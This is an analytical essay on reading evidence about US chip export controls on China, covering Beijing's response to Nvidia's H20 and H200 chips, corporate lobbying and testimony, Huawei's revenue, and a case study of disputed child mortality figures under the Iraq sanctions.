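The same words can serve several aims, so it is especially helpful to compare what a speaker tells different audiences. In November 2018 Xi said in a speech that foreign restrictions were forcing China onto "the road of self-reliance". CSIS reports that Chinese state media cut the phrase from their international editions. The cut gave foreign readers less warning that China intended to replace foreign products, while Chinese readers were still told to prepare for hard times.

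What a speaker avoids saying can also be useful evidence. In 2025 a reporter asked China's Commerce Ministry about American claims that Huawei already had chips equivalent to the H20. Agreeing could have made the control look futile, but according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, the spokesperson didn't address the comparison. The spokesperson instead criticised American guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips and asked Washington to remove more restrictions. That looks like bargaining, and Huawei's freedom to sell seems to be one of the things Beijing wanted.

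### The quiet after October 2022

The October 2022 controls were the most sweeping that Washington had imposed on China's chip industry, but CSIS describes Beijing's reaction as "relatively muted". Over the first few months, China criticised the controls in diplomatic meetings, filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization and reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new chip subsidies. It didn't announce the subsidies, and in January 2023 Bloomberg reported that the plan was on hold.

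CSIS's explanation is that China had begun its response in 2018, after ZTE. An observer could instead have concluded that the controls were harmless, or that Beijing had no good reply. In July 2018, a newspaper of China's science ministry ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners, seven of them in semiconductors. The national chip fund, launched in 2014 with $21 billion, received another $35 billion in 2019. Chinese companies bought so many spare chips and machines that foreign suppliers called the purchases "non-market demand".

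CSIS also judged that the controls had set leading Chinese chip companies back by years. If so, Beijing was quiet despite being badly hurt. One American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's drive to remove American technology had been "already an eleven" before October 2022. That remark is somewhat weaker evidence because it also defends the controls against the charge that they provoked the drive. The 2018 newspaper series and the 2019 fund are better evidence because both predate the controls.

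Beijing eventually retaliated, opening a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory maker, in 2023. Three months of silence had been too short a time to conclude that it would not retaliate.

### The chips that Beijing turned away

Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips are a rarer kind of evidence, because Washington offered relief from its export controls and Beijing hesitated to take it. Chinese companies had been eager to buy the H20. Brookings puts Nvidia's sales of the chip at $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, and says Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. When Washington agreed that July to license the H20 again, Rhodium expected Nvidia to find buyers easily but warned against assuming that Beijing would not interfere.

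Beijing interfered with Nvidia's sales in China. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", hidden features that might let outsiders monitor or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. In August, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia later stopped making it. When a Reuters reporter asked whether China had given such instructions, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied, "I am not aware of the situation you mentioned." In September, the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had tailored for China.

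In December 2025, Washington offered China the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. This time the Foreign Ministry said China had always favoured mutually beneficial cooperation, which Geopolitechs read as notably positive. Two ministries asked companies how many chips they needed, and in January, MERICS reports, Beijing approved about 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

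By mid-May 2026 Nvidia still hadn't sold any of the chips to China. Beijing was one cause, but Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* also attributes delay to the American State Department, which in early February was pressing for tighter conditions and a security review before licences went out. About ten Chinese companies had American licences by May, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said then that the company didn't know "whether any imports will be allowed into the country". Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own chips.

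In July Beijing relented a little. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. A week later, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that each buyer's American licence allowed up to 100,000, but that Beijing wanted most of them kept in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland, and Hong Kong couldn't supply enough power to run them.

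### Four explanations of the refusal

Some people took the refusal as proof that China no longer needed Nvidia. Xiang Ligang, a prominent Chinese technology commentator, argued in December 2025 that China could make its own AI chips, had suffered no shortage after giving up the H20, and even had idle computing centres. He predicted a cold response to the H200 and very small imports. In June 2026, Brookings listed a similar argument among several and concluded that American companies had lost the Chinese market for good.

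Chinese buyers disagreed with Xiang. A representative of one cloud company told the business magazine Caixin, in an interview that Geopolitechs summarises, that domestic chips only matched the H20 and that the H200 was the best commercial option. A consultant estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least 4 million AI chips, while no domestic maker except Huawei had shipped more than 100,000. Both accounts could be right if the idle centres held chips that were poor at training large models.

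A second explanation is that the refusal is a bargaining move. Dan Kim, a former official in the American chip subsidy programme, called the September 2025 restrictions "a signaling tool" for showing what was open to negotiation in trade talks. In Export Compliance Daily's *China’s US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation*, Kim also said that Beijing might really be willing to give up some AI capability for independence. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, cautioned in the same discussion that governments often have to carry out the threats they make in negotiations. Beijing could therefore end up enforcing a refusal that began as a bluff.

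Trump and Trivium both favour a third explanation, that Beijing is protecting an infant industry, one that can't yet compete with foreign rivals. Brookings compares the chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s China kept out Visa and Mastercard and accepted worse service while its own company, UnionPay, grew into an equal competitor. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in China only in 2024.

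Distrust of Washington strengthens the case for protection. The United States let Chinese companies build systems around the H20, then cut off sales without warning in April 2025. When it allowed sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Wang and Delach found concern about this dependence in authoritative Chinese commentary, especially dependence on CUDA, the Nvidia software that makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. The newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening couldn't repair trust.

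The last explanation is that Chinese officials disagreed or hadn't made up their minds. Miller said it was unclear whether the September restrictions were meant to keep foreign chips out or to gain leverage, "and perhaps Xi's not sure either". Wang and Delach describe a real debate in Chinese commentary, in which People's Daily and Securities Times acknowledged that China did not have enough chips suited to training.

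| Explanation | What it predicted | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in domestic chips | Companies would show little interest in Nvidia's | No H200 sales by mid-May 2026 | Companies' requests, the July approvals, rising black-market prices |
| Bargaining | Beijing would buy once it got a better offer | Washington offered a far better chip four months after Beijing turned away the H20 | Beijing still blocked most purchases |
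| Infant industry | Small, rationed purchases for work that domestic chips couldn't do | Buyers had to justify each request, and most licensed chips were to stay in Hong Kong | The approval of 400,000 in January, unless Beijing never meant to honour it in full |
| Divided counsel | Reversals and unwritten instructions | Approval in January, a blockade in spring, partial easing in July | Almost nothing could contradict it |

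The infant-industry explanation fit the evidence best. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who saw the July easing as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. Geopolitechs had reported the same plan in December, when officials were considering limits that tied each company's H200 purchases to its purchases of domestic chips. The request for high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips, also fits this explanation. Divided counsel probably explains some of the delays, but its main weakness as an explanation is that it would have fit almost any sequence of events.

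The most confident claim was the least accurate. Brookings put American companies' share of China's AI chip market at "exactly zero" in June, but according to IDC, Nvidia alone had about a third of it in the first half of the year, and Chinese buyers still wanted its chips.

Beijing's refusal of the chips wasn't good evidence that the controls did no harm to China's AI capabilities. Brookings itself said Chinese models lagged behind American ones because of a shortage of computing power. Beijing seems to have accepted some of that lag in exchange for a stronger chip industry later, though its technology companies would have preferred the chips.

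### The silence at the May summit

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on 15 May 2026 that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" at that month's summit between Trump and Xi. Brookings says only that the controls weren't a major topic. Both accounts come from the American side. The administration was already facing criticism at home for approving the H200, so Greer had a reason to reassure people that it hadn't traded away more chips. Lower-level officials from the two governments may still have discussed the controls.

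If the silence was real, an analyst might start with three possibilities and give each a one-in-three chance (all the numbers here are illustrative). The controls might hurt China's capability and Beijing might want them lifted, they might hurt but Beijing might find them useful enough to keep, or they might not hurt. She thinks silence at a summit was 20% likely in the first case and 60% likely in each of the other two. The silence therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that Beijing wants the controls lifted from 33% to 14%. Her estimate of the chance that the controls hurt falls much less, from 67% to 57%, because she thinks Beijing is as likely to stay silent about harmful controls it finds useful as about controls that do no harm.

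The July easing helps to separate those two. If she thinks Beijing was 60% likely to let in some H200s if the controls hurt, whether or not it wanted them lifted, and 20% likely if they didn't, her estimate that they hurt rises from 57% to 80%. She would still think Beijing probably finds the controls useful, at 60%.

Trivium's account also implied that Beijing would react more strongly to a sudden escalation, and the Commerce Ministry did threaten countermeasures after the November rule on remote access.

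### Who stopped the sales in November

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October, and had stopped shipping them. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, far more than had arrived by August but well short of the 400,000 that Beijing approved in January. The sales figure doesn't show how many chips reached the mainland.

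Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes Nvidia's new management as much more cautious about China since Jensen Huang left. Beijing may have stopped approving purchases, Washington may have pressured the company, or Nvidia may have decided on its own that the trade wasn't worth the trouble. If Nvidia reports no H200 sales to China next quarter, the figure will look the same as May's, but it won't be evidence of another Chinese refusal unless someone establishes that Beijing refused the chips.

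## Reading what companies say and lobby for

Kress gave the November sales figure to investors, who could sue Nvidia if it was false. When Nvidia talks to Congress about the same Chinese market, it is usually asking for permission to sell there. Analysts quote both kinds of statement as evidence about the chip controls, along with statements from Chinese companies and from American companies that want the controls kept.

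The table sets out what each kind of company wants and the most that its lobbying can show.

| Speaker | What it wants | What its lobbying can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's firms | Relief from the imposer, or help from their own government | They expect the restriction to matter to their business | How much the target as a whole has lost |
| The imposer's exporters | Permission to sell | They are losing revenue, or expect to | Whether the target is going without |
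| The imposer's firms that gain | Weaker competitors, or more of the product for themselves | They expect the restriction to bring them one or the other | Whether it serves the imposer's aim |

Huawei is a company of the first kind. Its declared spending on lobbying in Washington rose from $165,000 in 2018 to almost $3 million in 2019, the year the United States put it on the Entity List. In its 2021 letters, the embassy tried to get companies of the second kind to lobby for Beijing.

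### Lost sales

In July 2023 the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia planned a trip to Washington to argue against tighter chip controls. Leonard and King (2023) report in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China* that Qualcomm got more than 60% of its revenue from the China region, Intel about a quarter and Nvidia about a fifth. That revenue is enough to explain the trip. Qualcomm's revenue there came from smartphone parts, so a complaint from Qualcomm would have been almost no evidence about Chinese AI.

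Some exporters' losses were real. Makers of chip equipment such as Applied Materials had already cut billions of dollars from their sales projections. But a Chinese factory that stops buying an American machine may be going without one, or it may have bought a Dutch or Japanese one. The American company loses the sale and would make the same complaint in either case. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes Chinese chipmakers on a "shopping spree" for Dutch and Japanese equipment before those countries' controls took full effect.

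The companies also argued that losing their largest market would leave them less to spend on new technology and so weaken American leadership. This hasn't happened to Nvidia yet. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 106% on a year earlier, and forecast further growth while assuming no revenue from data-centre chips sold to China. Demand from the rest of the world made up for the lost sales in China many times over. Equipment makers had no such boom to count on in 2023, so their version of the argument may be stronger.

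### What spending on lobbying can signal

*Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* (Jan Potters and Frans van Winden, 1992) models an interest group that knows something a policymaker doesn't and can pay to lobby her. Lobbying is then a costly signal, like retaliation, and it is informative only if the group gains more from getting its way when its case is good than when it is bad. If lobbying is cheap, a group with a bad case sometimes pays too. The policymaker then gives way only some of the time, which keeps groups with bad cases from lobbying every time.

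An exporter who says that a control is futile fails this condition. Suppose, for illustration, that ending the control is worth 10 to the exporter if the target has no good substitutes, but only 2 if it does, because few customers would come back. A campaign costs 1 and has a 30% chance of success. The expected gain is 0.6 if the control is futile and 3 if it isn't, so the exporter campaigns only if the control is working. Changing the cost or the chance of success can't reverse this, because any campaign worth running when the control is futile is also worth running when it isn't. Heavy spending therefore can't support the claim that a control is futile, and it may be evidence against it.

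The argument has a weak point, because an exporter may care less about this year's customers than about stopping a rival from growing. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote to Congress in December 2026 that shutting American suppliers out of China could help Huawei gain scale. If that is what worries Nvidia, it could have a lot at stake even though Chinese buyers can buy elsewhere.

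When an American laboratory stands to gain from a control on Chinese laboratories, its lobbying for the control is some evidence that it thinks the control limits their capabilities. A control that didn't hamper them wouldn't protect the American laboratory from their competition. The evidence is weaker if the laboratory would also get more chips for itself, or if its managers support the control out of conviction.

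### Reading the disclosure filings

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter, and anyone can look up the reports. For the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million. It listed three bills under trade. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented computing power. Nvidia's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three White House offices about these matters.

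The form doesn't require a company to state its position on a bill. The $1.29 million also covers everything Nvidia lobbied on that quarter, including energy, labour and defence, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it went to lobbying on China.

Nvidia's lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter of 2025. Legis1, which tracks Congress, counted $1.9 million spent by Nvidia's own lobbying team in those three months, equal to more than a third of its total of $5.31 million since 2015. Lobbying spending depends on both a company's stakes and its chance of success. Nvidia's stakes may have risen that summer, but its chance of success had also risen, since Washington licensed the H20 chip in August.

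Nvidia reported $4.97 million in lobbying spending for 2025, about a fifth of one percent of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips it sold to China in a single quarter of 2026. If half of that revenue was profit, raising the chance of one such quarter by less than half a percentage point would have covered the whole year's lobbying. A company with a hundredth of Nvidia's stake in China might have spent as much, so the amount doesn't show whether a company's stake is large or modest.

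Official totals can also miss a good deal. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China. He had also helped direct lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, according to the report. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) could not trace about $3.7 million of that total to the filings. Payments to outside firms may explain part of the gap. According to a filing with the U.S. Senate (2026), Nvidia paid one such firm, BGR, $120,000 in the last quarter of 2025, though Nvidia may have included that sum in its own total. The form also has no line for access to the president. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang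 discussed export controls with Donald Trump in person in early December 2025, the month in which Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200.

Companies on the other side now spend similar amounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI about $1.2 million. The two AI companies told Congress they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so their totals are not a measure of spending on chip controls. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that the three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures add up to $4.4 million, so the two sources must be counting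 different things.

### When opponents bring out the truth

An official who can't trust either side might still learn the truth by listening to both. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts work out when this is possible. Their model assumes that a speaker can withhold evidence but can't lie.

Suppose an exporter's records show whether few, some or many of its chips have reached a banned country, and it wants an official to believe "few". If the records show "few", the exporter will produce them. If it produces nothing, a sceptical official will infer that the answer is "some" or "many". An exporter whose records show "some" will therefore produce them too, to avoid being taken for "many". The official can then take silence to mean "many", and so learns the truth from a single biased source.

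A credulous official would not draw these inferences, but she doesn't need to if a rival has the same records and wants the opposite outcome. If she believes something false, one of the two companies will want her to know the truth and will show her the evidence.

Companies in the American debate over chip restrictions have opposing interests. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions hadn't slowed China's progress in AI, according to Fortune. On television he has said that China has "all the chips they need" and that Huawei is "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of Chinese laboratories, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek didn't mean the controls had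 failed. Later that year Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers serve American buyers first (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

But the debate doesn't meet the model's other conditions. Anthropic doesn't have Nvidia's sales records, and neither company can count all the chips in China. The two also aren't pure opponents, since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

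Many of the claims also can't be checked. "All the chips they need" doesn't specify what the chips are for, and if it were literally true, Nvidia would have little to gain from selling there. Supporters of the controls also make claims that can't be checked when they argue from what would have happened if the Biden administration had allowed the exports, as Allen (2025) did in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

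Comparing claims from opposing sides works better on narrow factual points. While Huang was praising Huawei's progress, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department that available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip was made in Taiwan and South Korea, not in China (House China Select Committee's *Moolenaar* (2025)). Moolenaar wants tighter controls, so he had a reason to look for this evidence, while Nvidia did not. Others can check his claim by taking the chip apart.

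### Nvidia before Congress

In June 2026 Huang declined Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify under oath about chip sales to China and instead offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. By mid-November the FBI, Congress and Nvidia's own board were investigating the company over matters that included chip smuggling and sales to China (Bragg 2026, *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal*). Huang resigned that month over personal relationships but returned before the month ended. He answered questions from House members on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

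For years, Jensen Huang had professed certainty that Nvidia's chips weren't being diverted to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. But he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). The admission went against Nvidia's interest, because it helps the case for bills such as the Chip Security Act. It added little to what people knew about smuggling, since Chinese dealers had been quoting prices for banned servers all year. It is more useful as evidence of how far to trust his earlier denials, which he made when he wasn't under oath and was trying to sell more chips.

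Huang was more careful in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, was doing so. Because these statements are about his beliefs, they could be true even if a great many chips were diverted. He also wrote that China "wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips", which is hard to reconcile with China having all the chips it needs, unless he meant that it has enough lower-grade chips.

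In the House interview, Huang mostly said that he didn't know. The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). These answers covered many subjects, so the count isn't evidence of how much diversion there was. Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning works only if the official is sure that the speaker has the evidence. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose she thinks it equally likely that there was little diversion or a lot, and that a company which knew there was little would prove it. If she is 90% sure that the company knows, its failure to produce proof has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a lot of diversion, and her estimate rises from 50% to 91%. If she is only 20% sure, the ratio is 1.25 and her estimate rises to 56%. So a chief executive who persuades Congress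 that he was ignorant also makes it harder to infer that his company was hiding something. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that if Huang's answers were true, they showed "willful blindness".

Huang's critics are interested parties too. Mast, describing a private interview, said Huang had "recanted" on smuggling. At the Senate hearing, Warren alleged that Huang had repeatedly lied to the public and his investors to justify selling to China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The investigations are still open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, alleges a "long running and brutal lobbying and influence campaign" to let China have as many advanced chips as possible, including through smuggling and remote access. If that is right, it shows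 how much Nvidia wanted the sales, but not whether the controls have held Chinese laboratories back. Nvidia could be right or wrong about that, whatever its motives.

### What companies tell investors

A company whose shares trade in the United States can face lawsuits and fines if it misleads investors about something that matters to the share price. Lying to Congress is a crime, but most lobbying consists of opinions and predictions, and it is very hard to prove that someone lied about those.

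An exporter that wants a control lifted gains if officials think it is badly hurt, but its managers want investors to think it is healthy. A firm in the targeted country that tells investors about damage is likewise admitting something it would prefer to hide. CSIS reports that in February 2023 SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, warned that mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant might start one to two quarters late because of "difficulties in securing key equipment". SMIC specified a plant, a cause and a length of delay, none of which appears in the Commerce Ministry's protests, and its warning is evidence of an effect on capability.

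The delay is more credible than the explanation for it. Managers of late projects like to blame someone else, and Chinese investors would readily accept export controls as an excuse. The delay was also only one or two quarters at one plant, much less than the years-long setback that some American analysts were describing.

Forecasts deserve more caution than reports of past results. American law largely protects companies from lawsuits over forecasts that come with proper warnings, and managers often set forecasts low so that they can beat them. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming none from data-centre chips in China. It then sold $2.4 billion of those chips there. Licences and Chinese approvals were uncertain, so the sales don't show that the forecast was dishonest, but anyone who had cited it as proof that China was closed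 to Nvidia would have been wrong within three months.

A listed company can also say nothing about the chips it rents abroad, so analysts' questions on the earnings calls of companies such as Tencent and Alibaba can be as useful as the prepared remarks.

### Huawei's $30 billion

Huawei isn't listed on any stock exchange, so its founder, Ren Zhengfei, risked no shareholder lawsuit over his revenue forecasts. On 17 June 2019, a month after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, he told an audience in Shenzhen that revenue would fall about $30 billion short of the company's plans over two years, leaving it at around $100 billion in both 2019 and 2020. He expected a recovery in 2021. In May he had told Japanese reporters that growth would slow only slightly.

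Huawei's annual reports give the revenue that followed.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | American restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | Not yet on the Entity List |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | Entity List from May, with some temporary exemptions |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | From May and August, limits on chips made abroad with American technology |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | The 2020 limits in force all year |

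Huawei's revenue, by its own conversion to dollars, was about $123 billion in 2019 and $137 billion in 2020, far above Ren's $100 billion. In 2021, the year he had expected a recovery, it was almost exactly $100 billion.

An analyst who checked Ren's forecast in the spring of 2020 would have found revenue growing as fast as before the restriction. It would have been premature to conclude that Ren had exaggerated, or that the Entity List hadn't even imposed costs on Huawei. The company had spent 2019 filling its warehouses, and its inventories grew by about 73%. American suppliers had found that they could legally keep selling it some goods made outside the United States. Chinese customers had bought more Huawei products, and the company's revenue at home rose by 36%.

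Huawei's fall in 2021 doesn't show that Ren was right but early, either. In June 2019 he was forecasting the effect of the Entity List, and most of the fall came after Washington's 2020 rules stopped foreign chipmakers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, from supplying Huawei. The Entity List applied on its own for only a year, so nobody can say what it would have done in two, and Ren's forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted.

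The 2021 figure also overstates what China lost. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, because it could no longer get the parts. Honor kept selling phones under Chinese owners, but Huawei's accounts no longer included those sales. By 2024 Huawei's revenue was back up to 862 billion yuan.

The early check should have moved her estimate a little. Suppose, for illustration, that she began with a 50% chance that the Entity List would eventually do Huawei serious damage. Knowing about the stockpile, she might have put the chance of a good first year at 70% if serious damage was coming and 90% if it wasn't. That likelihood ratio of 0.78 lowers her estimate to 44%. If she had forgotten about the stockpile and used 20% instead of 70%, her estimate would have fallen to 18%.

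Other figures in the same 2019 annual report were better clues than the total. Revenue in the Asia-Pacific region outside China fell by 14% as Huawei's new phones were losing access to Google's apps, which most buyers abroad wanted and buyers in China didn't use. Inventories also grew, and a company that expects to keep buying parts doesn't usually need to store so many.

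## Sanctions cases where complaints misled

An analyst who relied on Huawei's 2019 revenue would have underestimated the harm. Complaints can have the opposite effect, leading people to see harm that didn't happen or to expect real harm to make a government give in. Historians and demographers have checked three such cases against other evidence: UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, the American colonies' boycotts of Britain in the 1760s and 1770s, and the cotton embargo on Britain by the Confederacy, the slave states that left the United States in 1861.

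### Child deaths in Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council cut off most of Iraq's trade. The sanctions stayed in place after a war drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, because the Council also wanted Iraq to destroy its weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein's government wanted the sanctions lifted, and its most powerful argument was that they were killing children.

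The first very large estimate of child deaths came from a 1995 survey of families in Baghdad by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The Iraqi government supplied the interviewers. According to *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (Spagat, 2010), the survey found 41 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births in the five years before the sanctions, and 198 in the five years after. The researchers Sarah Zaidi and Mary Fawzi applied the Baghdad rates to the whole country, blamed the entire increase on the sanctions, and estimated that 567,000 children had died.

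In 1999 a larger survey by Unicef, the UN children's agency, seemed to confirm the disaster. It covered about 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq, which Saddam controlled, and 14,000 in the Kurdish north, which he had lost after the war. In the centre and south the Iraqi government again supplied the interviewers, mostly junior doctors and recent medical graduates. They recorded each mother's full history of births and deaths, and an independent panel of experts found no problems with the survey. It showed under-five mortality rising from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

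Opponents concluded that the sanctions were killing children on an enormous scale, and defenders often accepted the claimed death toll. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, whether the sanctions were worth the deaths of half a million children. She answered, "we think the price is worth it", and later regretted not challenging the figure.

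Both sides of the argument over the 2003 invasion of Iraq then used the 1999 survey. Opponents used it to warn of what a war might do to an already weakened population. In 2010 Tony Blair, who had taken Britain into the war, told the official inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 before the invasion to 40, and said, "That's the result that getting rid of Saddam makes."

Blair compared an unreliable figure with a more reliable one. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares the 1999 survey with three national surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, which together covered about 75,000 households. All three put under-five mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000. They show a slight rise between 1990 and 1991 and no lasting jump.

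| Survey | Area | Interviewers | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births under sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, independent researchers | All Iraq | Mostly Jordanian students | 128 (January to August 1991, including the war) |
| 1995, Food and Agriculture Organization | Baghdad | Iraqi government | 198 |
| 1996, repeat interviews | Part of Baghdad | Iraqi staff working with foreign interviewers and supervisors | 38 |
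| 1999, Unicef | Centre and south | Iraqi government | 131 |
| 2004, 2006 and 2011 | All Iraq | Iraq's new authorities, working with UN agencies | About 40 |

The 1995 estimate was already in doubt by the time Unicef started its survey. Zaidi went back to Baghdad in 1996 with Jordanian interviewers and international supervisors, and her teams fully confirmed only nine of the deaths they checked and could not confirm 65. In 1997 she asked 26 women who had changed their stories to tell them again. Thirteen stood by their denials and nine went back to reporting a death, so the truth remained unclear. Zaidi published a partial retraction that year, saying that the real rate lay somewhere between the two surveys, but it received much less attention than the half-million estimate. She later told Spagat she guessed that some Iraqi interviewers had "recorded deaths when they did not take place".

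Experts took longer to give up the 1999 figures. In 2005 a working group for the UN's inquiry into its aid programme in Iraq used a 1997 Iraqi census to suggest that the government might have tampered with Unicef's data. The group estimated at most 68,000 excess child deaths between 1991 and 1996. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* recounts that demographers who trusted the Unicef survey estimated between 380,000 and 480,000 for 1991 to 1998. The census was poor, and Dyson (2006), in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990*, still thought that mortality had risen sharply. He changed his mind when two new surveys showed no sign of a sharp rise, and explained why in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson, 2009). The UN quietly revised its own estimates the same year.

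Nobody has found an order to falsify the survey, so Dyson and Cetorelli have to infer how it happened. Officials may have altered the data during entry, or the government may have pressured interviewers in the field. The best evidence of manipulation is that the 1999 survey differs sharply from a later one only in the areas Saddam's officials controlled. In the centre and south, the 1999 survey put the child death rate for the mid-1990s at 130 per 1,000, and the later survey put it at 56. In the Kurdish north, which his officials did not control, the rates were 68 and 78. Mothers may have forgotten or left out some deaths in the later surveys, but this would explain the gap only if mothers in the south left out far more than mothers in the north.

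The sanctions still did severe economic harm. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, and the sanctions greatly reduced the oil exports that paid for it. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry estimate that health funding fell by 90% during the 1990s. It also notes that income per person had already fallen by more than half before the sanctions, during the war with Iran in the 1980s. Food rationing and increasingly skilled evasion of the sanctions probably helped keep children alive. The government was right to complain of poverty, but its claim that child deaths had doubled was false.

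Some critics reject the correction or think it goes too far. Geneva International Centre for Justice's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* calls the 2017 paper an attempt to cover up crimes, and points out that Unicef's own staff designed the survey and analysed the results. It doesn't address the later surveys, but it includes a useful warning from Hans von Sponeck, who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq. When he checked Iraqi reports of civilians killed in air strikes, he sometimes found that they understated the deaths, so a government that inflates one figure may not inflate them all.

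Emersberger's stronger objection to Spagat was that even if Iraq's child mortality never jumped, it stopped falling, while Saudi Arabia's rate fell from 44 to 26 between 1991 and 1998. He calculated that about 100,000 fewer children would have died between 1990 and 2002 if Iraq had kept up its progress of the 1980s. Spagat agreed that the sanctions had probably slowed progress, but said that Iraq had been falling behind Saudi Arabia before they began, and that nobody could safely assign the deaths to one cause. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a cross-country comparison, finds that sanctions harm health about as much as armed conflict does. The correction to Iraq's child mortality figures is therefore no reason to assume that sanctions are harmless.

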